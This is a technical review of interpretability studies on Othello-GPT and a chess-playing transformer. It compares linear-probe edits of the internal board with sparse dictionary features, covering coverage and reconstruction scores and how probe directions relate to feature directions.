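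Editing one layer at a time gives a better idea of where the network uses the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* did this with an approximate inverse of the linear probe, which turns a desired board into an activation. Hazineh and colleagues picked two possible next moves at a point in a game. They ran the network on the game with the second move and edited one layer's activation to encode the board after the first move instead. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting scores for all moves and the scores the network gives when the first move is played. They compared this with the similarity without an edit, averaging over 50 games.

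The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect on the predictions, even though linear probes are close to their best there. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the layer at which their edits began. Starting too early disturbed layers that had not yet formed a reliable board. When they started too late, the probe's output matched the new board, but the network had too little computation left to work out new moves from it.

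This explanation also affects how to interpret the results from the one-layer networks of Hazineh and colleagues, whose predictions did not change when the represented board was edited. The probe reads the board after the network's only layer, and only the map that turns the activation into move scores follows. An edit there comes too late to affect any computation that uses the board. The layer could still use some of the board internally before producing its output, and this test would not detect it. The failed edits are therefore weak evidence that small networks ignore the board. In a network with four layers and one attention head, where later layers can use the edited board, the edits worked much as they did in the full-sized network.

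In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin made a more drastic change, replacing the whole residual stream after one layer, including anything in it that the board probe does not capture. The network had the original design, with an extra token for passing, and was trained on 5 million random games. Baldwin computed the replacement activation from a board, using the pseudo-inverse of the probe's weights. In about 28,000 trials, the replacement board came from a different game. The network's predictions fitted the new board best when the replacement came after layer 4 or 5, while the probes were most accurate after layer 6.

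The inserted vector contains only what the probe's 192 outputs can specify. Surprisingly, inserting it in the middle layers still lets the network separate legal from illegal moves fairly well. Replacements in early layers mostly failed because the later layers rebuilt the board of the real game. Baldwin suspects that those in late layers failed because the inserted vector lacked intermediate results that the network needs to calculate legal moves.

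### Edits that change more than they should

Baldwin also made the simpler kind of edit, adding a probe direction at one layer. Changing two discs at once after layer 4 gave nearly the right set of moves, and so did filling an empty square. Other edits also changed squares they were not meant to change. Flipping A1 from white to black should not have changed the legal moves in one test position, but the network then gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal. The probes showed that the edit had also flipped B2, because the directions for A1 and B2 are not perpendicular. The network's moves were right for a board with both discs flipped.

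Baldwin gives two possible causes. The network may store the two squares along overlapping directions, or only the probe's directions may overlap. A probe is trained for accuracy, so if B2 is a weak clue to A1, including some of B2's direction in its direction for A1 can make the probe slightly more accurate. In Baldwin's plots, the probe directions for neighbouring squares are more similar than those for distant ones, which fits either cause. Small overlaps add up when an edit covers many squares, and Baldwin judged it infeasible to flip ten or more discs by adding separate directions.

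Li and colleagues tried to prevent such side effects in their gradient edits by adding a penalty for changing the probe's prediction on any other square. Across the nine penalty strengths they tested, average errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.77, compared with 0.22 without the penalty, so the penalty did not clearly help.

Baldwin also trained a probe for whose turn it is, which reached over 99% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction in an early layer made the network predict moves for the other player. Over the next few layers, the network rebuilt the represented board with "mine" and "theirs" largely swapped, though some squares were wrong. This is what one would expect if the network uses the turn to work out who owns each disc. Edits in later layers, where most of the board was already computed, had to be much larger.

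In the other experiment, Baldwin trained a new network on games in which the players favoured one corner of the board, choosing the legal move closest to it 80% of the time. A probe identified the corner with up to 99% accuracy, but edits along its direction worked poorly. In the best attempt, the move closest to the new corner ranked first, but the network still favoured the old corner too. Stronger edits made it give all moves similar probabilities. The same edit also immediately scrambled the represented board. A player who favours a corner tends to have discs there, so a probe can identify the corner largely from the discs. When Baldwin trained the same kind of probe on the original network, which had never seen a corner preference, it still reached 93%. High probe accuracy for a property therefore doesn't guarantee that editing along the probe's direction can change that property alone.

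### Removing a square's directions

An edit along a probe direction can succeed even if the network holds a second copy of the board elsewhere, as long as the predictions depend mainly on the edited copy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) looked for such copies by deleting the probe directions and training new probes on what was left.

Singh and colleagues first trained a linear probe for each square on activations after layer 5, using 50,000 games, and the probes reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 other games. Only the differences between a probe's three rows affect its answer, so each probe depends on two directions, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. They then removed the activation's component in the plane of those two directions, leaving the other 510 dimensions intact, and trained a new probe on the same games. It reached 33% accuracy,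 the same as random guessing among three answers. They conclude that the representation of the board is unique.

The new probe should have found any second linear copy of a square's state in the remaining dimensions. Accuracy fell so far from 99.4% that an equally good linear copy at that layer is very unlikely. This means a dictionary has no separate linear code for the same square to find in those activations.

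But a new probe should score above 33% even after a perfect removal, since always answering "empty" would score about 53% in Li and colleagues' data. The activations also still contain the directions of the neighbouring squares, which should help the probe somewhat. Calculating accuracy separately for each of the three states and then averaging would explain the 33%, since a probe that always gives the same answer scores 100% on one state and 0% on the other two. Singh and colleagues do not describe such an average, and the low score could also come from a problem in training the new probes. The figure is stronger evidence that the original directions carry most of the readable information than that none remains after their removal.

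The test also covers only linear codes in one activation vector at one layer. A nonlinear probe might still recover the square, and the next layer can use attention to collect information from earlier moves again. Li and colleagues saw such repairs after their edits, which shows that the network does restore a square's state in this way. So the board's linear code can be unique within one activation while the board is still recoverable from the rest of the network. Singh and colleagues did not report how the removal changed the predicted moves, which would show how much the network can restore.

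### Probe edits and dictionary edits

All the Othello edits described so far rely on trained probes. Cao and colleagues reviewed the field in 2026 and cited dictionaries as a way to read the Othello board, but every Othello edit they cited used probes. The one study they cited that edits with both probes and dictionaries is about chess.

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer network on 94 million online chess games. The network chose legal moves 99.9% of the time. In each test, they found the piece the network was most likely to move and tried to delete it from the represented board by subtracting a vector for that piece on that square. They reported 88% success with vectors from linear probes and 41% with vectors from dictionaries.

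These percentages are not shares of successful edits. They are averages of what Davis and colleagues call legal move probability mass, the total probability that the network gives to moves that are legal on a particular board:

$$P(y \mid B) = \sum_{v \,\in\, G_B} y_v$$

where $y_v$ is the probability of move $v$ and $G_B$ is the set of legal moves on board $B$. Strictly, $v$ is a single token such as a square, because the network writes a chess move in two or three parts. Without an edit, the network gives 99.7% of its probability to moves that are legal on the real board.

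An edit that has no effect still scores about 40% on the new board. The network gives its top move about 60% of its probability on average, and deleting the piece makes that move illegal, but most of the other moves stay legal. Davis and colleagues measured this baseline at 41.0%. The dictionary edits scored only slightly higher, so their reported 41% means that they had almost no effect. The linear probes raised the score from 41% to 88.8%. The size of the edit doesn't explain this increase, because a random vector of the same length left the network's top move unchanged in 98.75% of cases.

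The dictionary edits clearly performed worse, but they were not edits of single dictionary features. Davis and colleagues built the edit vectors in two ways. In one, they trained a linear probe on the feature activations and passed its weights through the decoder to get a vector in activation space. In the other, they took the difference between the average feature activations for positions where the piece is on the square and for positions where it is not.

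It is questionable how much the difference of averages reveals about dictionaries. The decoder is linear, so decoding the difference gives

$$W_d\left(\bar f_{\text{true}} - \bar f_{\text{false}}\right) = \bar{\hat x}_{\text{true}} - \bar{\hat x}_{\text{false}},$$

which is just the difference between two average reconstructions. If the dictionary reconstructs activations well, this is close to the difference between two average activations, which one can calculate without a dictionary. Such a difference also contains everything else that tends to go with the piece being there, such as the stage of the game. The plain difference of activations is not among the five kinds of vector that Davis and colleagues tested, so the failure could lie in the averaging.

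Their dictionaries also captured the chess board poorly. Each had 12,288 features, of which only 10 to 20 were active at a time, depending on the layer, while a chess position can have up to 32 pieces. In layers 3 to 7, where edits with the linear probes worked best, probes on the feature activations read the board with 78% to 81% accuracy, compared with 90% to 95% for probes on the raw activations. A probe on the token embeddings, before the network has computed anything, already reached 78%. Davis and colleagues attribute the failed edits mainly to features that mix unrelated pieces and squares, and less to information lost through sparsity. The low accuracy of the feature probes is consistent with both explanations.

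A closer equivalent for Othello would be to take a feature known to track one square, add or subtract its decoder direction, and score the result on Li and colleagues' benchmark, where the linear probes leave 0.10 errors. This would test the features themselves, in a network where dictionaries may capture the board better.

In both the chess study and the Othello work, the layer where a probe is most accurate is a poor guide to the best layer for an edit. In the chess study, the linear probes were most accurate in layers 7 and 8, but edits along their directions became less effective after layer 7.

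### Late positions and championship games

From about move 30, the legal moves often emerge in an earlier layer than the complete board. If the network had stopped using the board by then, editing its representation of the board should have little effect. But when Nanda and colleagues ran 1,000 edits after move 30, the average error fell from 1.988 to 0.112, a reduction of 94%.

They propose two explanations. The shortcuts possible late in the game may run alongside a separate computation that uses the full board. Or the network may make a rough prediction in early layers and correct it later using the board. Both explanations fit the result. The edits changed every layer, so they would have affected both an early shortcut and a later correction if both use the same square directions.

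Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits had less effect late in the game, and they suggest that the network may then rely on surface statistics. This need not conflict with what Nanda and colleagues found, because the methods differed. Hazineh and colleagues changed one layer at a time, which leaves any information collected in other layers in place. They also compared the scores of all moves, whereas Nanda and colleagues looked only at which moves scored highest. The network does become less reliable as the game goes on. Cao and colleagues found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% at move 58.

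Edits test one position at a time, so a network could pass every such test and still treat the same board differently depending on how the game reached it. Vafa and colleagues tested for this using behaviour alone. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, the network trained on championship games accepts a next move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

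Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and have a board that can be read almost perfectly, while probably memorising statistics of its training sequences. The network trained on championship games is a doubtful example, because about one in twenty of its top predictions was illegal and nonlinear probes read its board much less accurately than the board of the one trained on random games.

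Li and colleagues used their edits to map which squares affect a prediction in the championship network and in the network trained on random games. For each square, they changed the represented state and recorded how far the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares with a large effect were those whose discs make the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, because good players consider the whole board. Given the failures that Vafa and colleagues found, the network could also have only learned which moves usually follow which patterns in expert games. The maps are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

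## Looking for the board without labels

Linear probes found the directions used in these edits only after researchers chose mine/theirs labels. If a dictionary contains a feature that is active whenever D5 is "mine", training produced that feature without labels.

Researchers disagree about how much of the board dictionaries find. In one experiment, a dictionary had good features for only 5% of the square states tested. In another, the board rebuilt from a dictionary's features had an F1 score of 0.95. The two experiments used different networks and dictionaries, but much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted as finding a square.

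### Features of every type

In February 2024, He and colleagues published a catalogue of the features they found in their 6-layer network. They trained it on about a billion games, and 99.5% of its predicted moves were legal. They trained it without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, because dropout encourages a network to store the same information more than once.

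They trained their dictionaries on the output of each attention layer and each MLP, before the network adds it to the residual stream. Each dictionary had 1,024 features for 128-dimensional activations. A dictionary trained on one part's output shows what that part adds to the stream. Dictionaries trained on the stream itself at different layers would describe it with different sets of vectors, so comparing them would not directly show what the layers in between had added.

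To interpret a feature, He and colleagues ran 1.2 million positions through the network and kept the 2,048 that activated it most. They then plotted what those positions had in common, including the latest move, the legal moves, the flipped discs and the average board in mine/theirs form. For one feature in the first attention layer, the latest move was on F1 in all 2,048 positions, so they labelled it "current move F1". The types of feature they found depend on the part of the network:

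| Part of the network | What the features respond to | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer and first four MLPs | The latest move, sometimes with the disc it flips | Move on G3; move on A4 that flips the disc above |
| Second attention layer to fifth MLP | The owner of a disc | F1 is theirs; E2 is mine |
| Last attention layer | Empty squares | C3 is empty |
| Last MLP | Legal moves | B3 is legal |

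The features in the last row also directly raise the score of the move they represent. He and colleagues conclude that dictionaries find every type of feature that earlier probing studies had found. The most interesting type is the owner of a disc, because the dictionaries learned "mine" and "theirs" without those labels. But the researchers plotted the board only in mine/theirs form, so they could have overlooked features for disc color. A feature for a black disc would have looked blurred in these plots, since a black disc is "mine" at some moves and "theirs" at others.

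He and colleagues found every type of feature, but they don't report how many of the 192 square states had one. Their labelling method could not have settled this by itself, because it used only the 2,048 positions where a feature was strongest. Those are 0.17% of the sample, while a typical square is "mine" in a far larger share of positions. The plots therefore show what is true when a feature is most active, but not how often the feature is active when E2 is "mine".

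He and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their dictionaries. About 75% of the features in each one were dead (never active on 50,000 inputs), which leaves about 256 live features. In the late MLPs, the average number of active features was close to 128, the number of dimensions. At that density, a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are meaningful, because almost any large set of vectors contains 128 that can rebuild any vector in 128 dimensions. He and colleagues suspect that their sparsity penalty was too weak. They also think that Othello needs denser features than language does, since a network has to describe many squares at once.

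### Counting the squares

In March 2024, another team published a study whose main result was that a dictionary had found only 9 of 180 board features. Cao and colleagues nevertheless list it among the work showing that dictionaries recover the state of the board.

The team trained a new network with the same design as the original Othello-GPT, but on only 640,000 games. About 5% of its predictions were illegal moves, compared with 0.01% for the original. They then trained mine/theirs probes on the residual stream after layer 6, and these mislabelled 10% of squares. For 180 of the 192 square states, the probe direction detected the state with an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 were the states of the four centre squares. The team wanted to know how many of the 180 also had a dictionary feature with an AUROC above 0.9.

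This is a demanding test for a sparse feature. Suppose a feature is never active when a square state is false, and is active in a share $r$ of the cases when it is true. It then ranks those cases correctly and ties on the rest, so

$$\text{AUROC} = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r) = \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

Such a feature must catch more than 80% of the true cases to score above 0.9. One that is always right but catches only half of them scores 0.75, so it doesn't count.

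The dictionary had 1,024 features. About 122 were active at a time, and 0.2% were dead. Nine features passed, and all nine showed whether a square was empty. The best feature for a disc's owner scored 0.86 on a corner square, and the best away from the corners scored 0.83.

Ten dictionaries trained with different random seeds gave a similar pattern. Most of the features that passed were for the corners and the squares around the centre. Only the corner features separated "mine" from "theirs" well enough to pass, and corners are easy cases because a disc there can never flip. None of the features that passed required the network to work out any flips.

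Other researchers questioned the set-up. The network was weak, and the dictionary may have needed more training. Each feature also had to use the same direction for its encoder and decoder, which most dictionaries don't require. And layer 6 might be too late, since edits to the board representation work best in the middle of the network.

The team tried separate encoder and decoder directions and earlier layers, which raised the count to 33 of 180. The choice of layer seems to have mattered most. A dictionary on layer 3 had up to 30 features that passed, whereas separating the two directions helped only a little. The successes were still uneven, and layer 3 had a good feature for only one of the 60 states of the 20 squares between the edge of the board and the ring around the centre.

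The weak network is probably not the main reason for the low count. Another group had trained dictionaries of several sizes on layer 6 of Li and colleagues' network and described the results as extremely similar. A researcher using the same network found that single-square features were rare in late layers and more common in the middle ones, and that late features often represented a combination of neighbouring squares. Neither gave a count, so their findings are only rough confirmation.

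Another objection was that single squares may be the wrong target for a dictionary. One of the 1,024 features was most active when five neighbouring squares in a line were all white, and less active when the five squares beside them were all white. This feature is easy to understand, but a count of single-square classifiers doesn't include it.

### Which layers have board features

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* returned to this approach in 2025, training dictionaries on all eight layers of its own Othello network, with ten seeds. For each seed, it took the 50 best features with an AUROC above 0.7 for some state of a square, and counted how often each square appeared. In the first layer, the squares were mostly corners and edges. In layers 2 and 4, more of them were in the centre, where discs flip often.

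These maps show how often a square appears among the best features, so they don't update the count of square states that have a feature, out of 192. The threshold of 0.7 is also lenient, since a feature with no false alarms passes if it detects only 40% of the true cases.

The dictionary maps are also an uncertain basis for comparing dictionaries with probes. The researchers judged them clearer and more structured than maps meant to represent the linear probes. But the probe maps count individual MLP neurons whose weights point roughly the same way as the probe direction for "mine" (cosine similarity above 0.2), which is weak evidence of what the probe itself can decode. The probes' own accuracy rose from layer to layer, as in earlier studies.

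The researchers also reported a new kind of feature, for stable discs, which can't be flipped for the rest of the game. Most of these features were in layers 2 to 4, and individual features reached an AUROC of 0.95. If the network tracks stability, this would be a good example of a dictionary finding something nobody had probed for.

However, the labels used to identify these features mark an edge disc as stable if it is next to a stable disc of either colour. This rule is unreliable because a white disc beside a black corner can still flip if Black plays on its other side. Since the labels ignore colour, they mainly record whether the squares leading to a corner are full, which the list of moves shows directly.

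One feature in layer 2 scored 0.95 for the stability of a corner, then 0.91, 0.89, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85 for the next five squares along the same edge. A simpler feature that is active whenever that corner is full would produce this kind of decline, because most discs labelled stable near a corner depend on that corner being full. The researchers note that the features varied between two seeds, and that apparent stability features might be made up of simpler ones for corners and edges.

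### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the count with two scores. Coverage measures how well single features match single squares, and board reconstruction measures how much of the board one can recover from all the features together. The team trained each dictionary on 300 million activations from the residual stream after the sixth layer of Li and colleagues' published network.

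Both scores start by turning each feature into a yes/no classifier. Feature $i$ counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest value it reaches in the data:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Karvonen and colleagues tried values of $t$ from 0 to 0.9 and kept the best, which was usually 0.2 or less.

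For coverage, they choose a set $G$ of board properties. In Othello it has 128 members: "mine" and "theirs" for each of the 64 squares. For each property $g$, they find the single feature that classifies it best and take its F1 score. Coverage is the average of these scores:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{t} \max_{i} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

A score of 1 would mean that every property has its own perfect feature.

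Board reconstruction takes two steps. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues find every property that a feature predicts with a precision of at least 0.95, and attach those properties to it as labels. A feature can have several labels or none. On another 1,000 games, they look at which features are on at each position and predict every property that at least one of them has as a label. If $\hat{b}_t(x)$ is the board predicted in this way and $b(x)$ the true one, the score over a set $D$ of test positions is

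$$\text{Reconstruction} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \max_{t} F_1(\hat{b}_t(x);\, b(x))$$

A feature that is on only when two particular discs are both "mine" gets a label for each of them, although it misses many positions where just one of them is. It therefore helps reconstruction more than coverage. These are the best Othello scores for each method:

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
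|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The features of a good dictionary contain nearly all the information about the board, but their score is 0.05 below perfect, compared with 0.01 for the probe. The best coverage and the best reconstruction may come from different dictionaries, because each is the highest value in a large sweep.

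Reconstruction does use labels, but only after training. The labelling step cannot account for most of its success, even with thousands of features to label, because the same procedure recovers almost nothing from the random network.

These scores also test the claim in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* that dictionaries are the more robust guide. The linear probe does better on both scores for the state of individual squares. Dictionaries might still be better at finding combinations of squares, which neither score includes as targets.

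Karvonen and colleagues did not score empty squares, which are the easiest states, and their reconstruction score lets features work together. Their reconstruction of 0.95 therefore cannot be compared directly with the earlier result of 9 of 180. In the count of March 2024, all nine of the original successes were for empty squares, so none of them would have added to coverage.

The second is that they used only activations from just before White's moves. At these positions "mine" always means white, so a feature for a white disc would score the same as one for a disc of the player to move. The scores can't show which code the dictionary found. Karvonen and colleagues do say, from looking at the features, that the interpretable ones usually follow the player to move, which agrees with the catalogue of He and colleagues.

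Better training methods helped. For Othello, the shrinkage caused by the ordinary sparsity penalty left the reconstructions about 20% too short. Karvonen and colleagues tried to correct this with a penalty that changes during training:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)^{p}$$

They begin with $p = 1$, the ordinary penalty, and lower $p$ to 0.2, a method they call p-annealing. As $p$ shrinks, the sum gets closer to a count of active features. P-annealing raised coverage to about the level of gated dictionaries, which calculate separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Gated dictionaries take about 50% more computation to run.

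Dictionaries with 8,192 features also recovered more of the board than those with 4,096, scoring higher on both coverage and reconstruction. But the two sizes did equally well on the usual measures that need no labels: the number of active features, and how well the network predicts moves when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activation. A researcher without the true boards could not have told from these measures which size had recovered more of the board.

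### What counts as full coverage

A coverage of 0.52 looks low. A feature that makes no false alarms gets an F1 score of 0.52 by catching about 35% of the true cases. A feature that is always on does nearly as well, with an F1 score of 0.4. About half of the squares are occupied on average, so a square is "mine" roughly a quarter of the time, and always answering "mine" has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1.

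However, the highest possible coverage may not be 1. Cao and colleagues used the evaluation code of Karvonen and colleagues and found that it divides by 192 properties, counting "empty" as a third state of each square. Because the code gives no score for empty squares, only 128 properties can contribute. The maximum is therefore

$$\frac{128}{192} \approx 0.667$$

If this also applies to the published figure of 0.52, the average over the 128 scored properties is 0.78. A feature with that score and no false alarms would catch about 64% of the cases instead of 35%. The dictionaries would have a fairly good feature for the typical square, and the gap between them and the probe would shrink by more than half.

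The published description suggests that the maximum coverage is not 0.667. Karvonen and colleagues define 128 Othello properties and divide by that number. They also report a coverage of 0.99 for the linear probe, which would be impossible with a maximum of 0.667 unless they calculated the probe's coverage separately.

The results of Cao and colleagues still make the lower maximum more likely. Many of the dictionaries they scored came from Karvonen and colleagues' release, and with the 192-property code their coverage peaked near 0.5. If the original figure of 0.52 had been an average over 128 properties, the same dictionaries should have peaked at about 0.35. Cao and colleagues say they left their values uncorrected so that readers could compare them with the earlier ones, which suggests they think both have the same maximum.

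The dictionary trained on the random network has a coverage of 0.27, lower than the roughly 0.4 that an always-on feature would score, although a dictionary might have no such feature. Dividing 0.27 by 0.667 gives 0.40, the value expected if the best features do little more than stay on. The best estimate of the dictionaries' real coverage is therefore about 0.78, but determining it for certain would require a new calculation with the original data.

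### Eight kinds of dictionary at the same sparsity

The 2026 comparison also shows how much the results depend on the kind of dictionary. With their default settings, the eight kinds that Cao and colleagues tested had from 32.5 to 1,808 active features at a time, so a difference in scores could have come from sparsity alone. To reduce this problem, they set a common target of about 219 active features, the average across the best version of each kind, and used the version of each kind that was closest to it. The eight chosen dictionaries had between 184 and 260 active features out of 8,192.

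Board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938 across the eight dictionaries, even though their sparsity was nearly equal. All eight were trained on the same layer of the same network, where a linear probe decodes the board with 99.4% accuracy. A dictionary's low reconstruction score is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a board representation, or even that the representation is hard to decode.

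The highest score is close to the 0.95 of Karvonen and colleagues, but it does not independently confirm their result, because they trained and released five of the eight dictionaries, including the standard, gated and p-annealed kinds. The two groups also calculate F1 slightly differently. Karvonen and colleagues average over boards, while Cao and colleagues pool the squares of all positions and calculate one score.

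The lowest score also needs caution, because Cao and colleagues selected each dictionary for its sparsity, not its performance. This put any kind of dictionary that works best with many fewer or many more active features at a disadvantage. Their own three dictionaries also used rescaled activations, while the five released ones used the raw values. The range of scores shows what these eight dictionaries recover at one level of sparsity, but it doesn't establish how the designs rank.

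Their main purpose was to detect illegal moves without training on examples of them. They measured the distance between the activations at consecutive moves,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2,$$

and compared it with the usual distance at that point in legal games. After an illegal move, the steps tend to be shorter than usual. The detector averages over four moves on either side to see whether the steps change at the suspected move.

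This detector had an AUROC of 0.68 on the raw activations. Measuring the same distance between lists of feature activations raised the AUROC for several of the eight dictionaries, to about 0.75 for the gated one, but some did no better than the raw activations. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached 0.94 on held-out games. The detector itself needs no examples of illegal moves, but Cao and colleagues needed them to find out that the gated dictionary worked best.

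### An unusual target for a sparse method

The case for dictionaries depends on superposition, which the board in Othello-GPT doesn't require. Two directions are enough to separate the three states of a square, so the 64 squares need at most 128 directions. The residual stream has 512 dimensions, enough to store every square without overlap. The board also isn't sparse, since every square has a state at every move.

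*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studies a network trained on taxi routes, which represents 4,516 street intersections in Manhattan with vectors of 1,600 numbers. Unlike in Othello-GPT, there are more places than dimensions, and the taxi is at only one place at a time. The directions for the intersections overlap, and 90% of their variance lies in 244 dimensions. This is much closer to the situation dictionaries were designed for.

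But Beckmann and colleagues used labels to find those directions. They trained linear probes, and they also averaged the activations recorded at each intersection and subtracted the overall average. The second method worked best, identifying 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Their results therefore don't add to the board features that dictionaries have found, but they suggest that Othello is a harder test for dictionaries than one would expect from its small board.

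The number of active features supports the same conclusion. The dictionary that reconstructed the Othello board with an F1 score of 0.938 had at least 184 features active at a time, nearly three times the number of squares. Even if 64 of them each represented the state of one square, most of the active features would represent something else.

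## Comparing a probe direction with a dictionary feature

Good dictionaries recover nearly the whole board, but for a typical square no single feature does as well as a linear probe. One way to investigate this is to measure the angle between each probe direction and the closest dictionary feature. The angle is informative only if the two vectors being compared have the same function, and each feature has two vectors with different functions.

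### Reading directions and writing directions

A probe direction is used only to read information from an activation, whereas a dictionary feature has an encoder direction for reading and a decoder direction for reconstructing the activation. Earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder direction alone. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a feature as both directions together and describes the decoder direction as writing to the residual stream. However, a dictionary writes there only if a researcher puts its output back into the network. Otherwise, the attention heads and MLPs do the writing, and the decoder direction is an estimate of what they wrote.

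The best direction for reading a property need not be the one along which the network writes it. Suppose the network stores the owners of two squares, A and B, as +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", along two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.6:

$$x = m_A u_A + m_B u_B, \qquad u_A = (1,\ 0), \qquad u_B = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

Reading along $u_A$ gives $m_A + 0.6\,m_B$, which mixes in the owner of B. Reading along $w_A = (1,\ -0.75)$ gives exactly $m_A$, because the negative component cancels B's contribution. The cosine between this reading direction and the writing direction $u_A$ is only 0.8.

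Adding $w_A$ to the activation would also be a poor edit. Since $w_A = 1.56\,u_A - 0.94\,u_B$, the edit would push B towards "theirs" as well as pushing A towards "mine".

Researchers who decode brain signals face the same problem. *Envelope reconstruction of speech and music highlights stronger tracking of speech*, a study of EEG recordings, warns that a decoder's weights may serve to cancel irrelevant correlations in the data and need not show the neural response itself. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* converts such weights into an "activation pattern" with a formula from Haufe and colleagues:

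$$a = \Sigma_x\, w\, \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the recorded signals and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ is the variance of the decoder's output. If A and B are independent, applying the formula to $w_A$ gives (1, 0), the writing direction $u_A$.

The formula also gives the vector that, when multiplied by the decoder's output, best rebuilds the signals in the least-squares sense. A dictionary's decoder direction is trained for nearly the same task, although it shares the task with many other features and the sparsity penalty affects the result. The encoder direction is therefore the natural counterpart of a probe direction, and the decoder direction corresponds to the pattern calculated from the probe.

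Even the pattern may differ from the direction the network wrote. If the owners of squares A and B have a correlation of $\rho$, the formula gives $u_A + \rho\,u_B$, which includes part of B's direction. Neighbouring squares tend to have related states, so the pattern for one square will probably include part of its neighbours' directions.

We can also derive writing directions from reading directions by inverting the whole matrix of reading weights, as *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* does for brain–computer interfaces. Baldwin similarly used the pseudo-inverse of the board probe to build replacement activations. In the two-square example above, the inverse recovers $u_A$ and $u_B$ exactly. In Othello-GPT, the probe's 192 rows span at most 192 of the 512 dimensions, and the pseudo-inverse sets every component outside that span to zero, though the network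 may well write part of a square's state there.

The two-square example is also relevant to Baldwin's failed edit, in which turning A1 black turned B2 black too. If the network wrote the two squares along positively overlapping directions and the probe corrected for the overlap, as $w_A$ does, the edit would have pushed B2 away from black. The result fits better with a probe that uses B2 to help predict A1, although a negative overlap between the writing directions could also produce it.

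### What a cosine of 0.6 means

The comparison also depends on how one gets a direction from the probe. The probe has three rows for each square, and adding the same vector to all three doesn't change the softmax output. A long enough vector would make the rows point in almost the same direction, so only the differences between rows have a fixed meaning, and there is more than one difference to choose from.

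The team that counted 9 of 180 board features took the probe's row for one state and subtracted the average of the other two. Subtracting the mean of all three rows instead gives the centred row that Lee and colleagues compare, which is two-thirds as long but has the same direction. The "mine" row minus the "theirs" row has a different direction. Its cosine with the centred "mine" row is 0.87 if the three centred rows have equal length and lie 120 degrees apart. A feature that matched one of these directions perfectly would therefore seem not to match the other.

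A single probe direction can represent a disc's owner, with "mine" at one end and "theirs" at the other. A dictionary feature's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs a separate feature for each owner.

For each of the 192 probe directions, the team calculated the highest cosine similarity with any of the dictionary's 1,024 features. Each feature used the same direction for encoding and decoding, so the team did not have to choose which one to compare. They found the features fairly close to the probe directions but not identical, and argued that a similarity of 0.6 is enough, in theory and in practice, for almost perfect classification.

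A similarity of 0.6 is well above chance. The best of 1,024 random directions in 512 dimensions would typically reach about 0.14. The real chance level is probably higher, because probe directions and dictionary features both tend to lie along directions in which the activations vary.

Whether 0.6 is enough for classification depends on the rest of the vector. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.6 to the direction $u$ has the form

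$$v = 0.6\,u + 0.8\,w,$$

where $w$ is perpendicular to $u$. If the activations hardly vary along $w$, then $v$ separates the states as well as $u$ does, only with smaller scores. But suppose $w$ is the direction of another square, stored with equal strength. The score is then $0.6\,m_A + 0.8\,m_B$, whose sign always follows B, and its AUROC for A is only 0.75. The same cosine can therefore belong to a perfect classifier of one square or to a better classifier of another.

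This matters in practice, because the team came across several features that were close to a probe direction but classified its square badly.

One of these was the feature for a run of five white discs from F2 to F6. Its activations formed two distinct groups, but the groups did not correspond to the states of a single square.

A feature that combines several squares can be close to the probe direction for each of them. If $k$ squares have perpendicular directions of equal length, their sum has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each one, which is 0.71 for two squares, 0.58 for three and 0.45 for five. A cosine of about 0.6 could therefore come from a feature that combines three squares or from an imperfect feature for a single square.

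### Why a sparsity penalty can favour combinations

A dictionary has less reason than a probe to pick up a faint signal, because squared reconstruction error assigns its capacity according to distance in activation space, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. Suppose a property moves the activation by a distance $s$ along its own direction, and a feature for it has activation $f$. Its contribution to the loss is

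$$(s - f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

which is smallest at $f = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that value is negative. A property that moves the activation by less than $\lambda/2$ is therefore not worth a feature of its own, however useful it might be to a probe.

The penalty can also affect properties that the network represents strongly. Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that the penalty may lead a dictionary to learn common combinations of features instead of the individual features.

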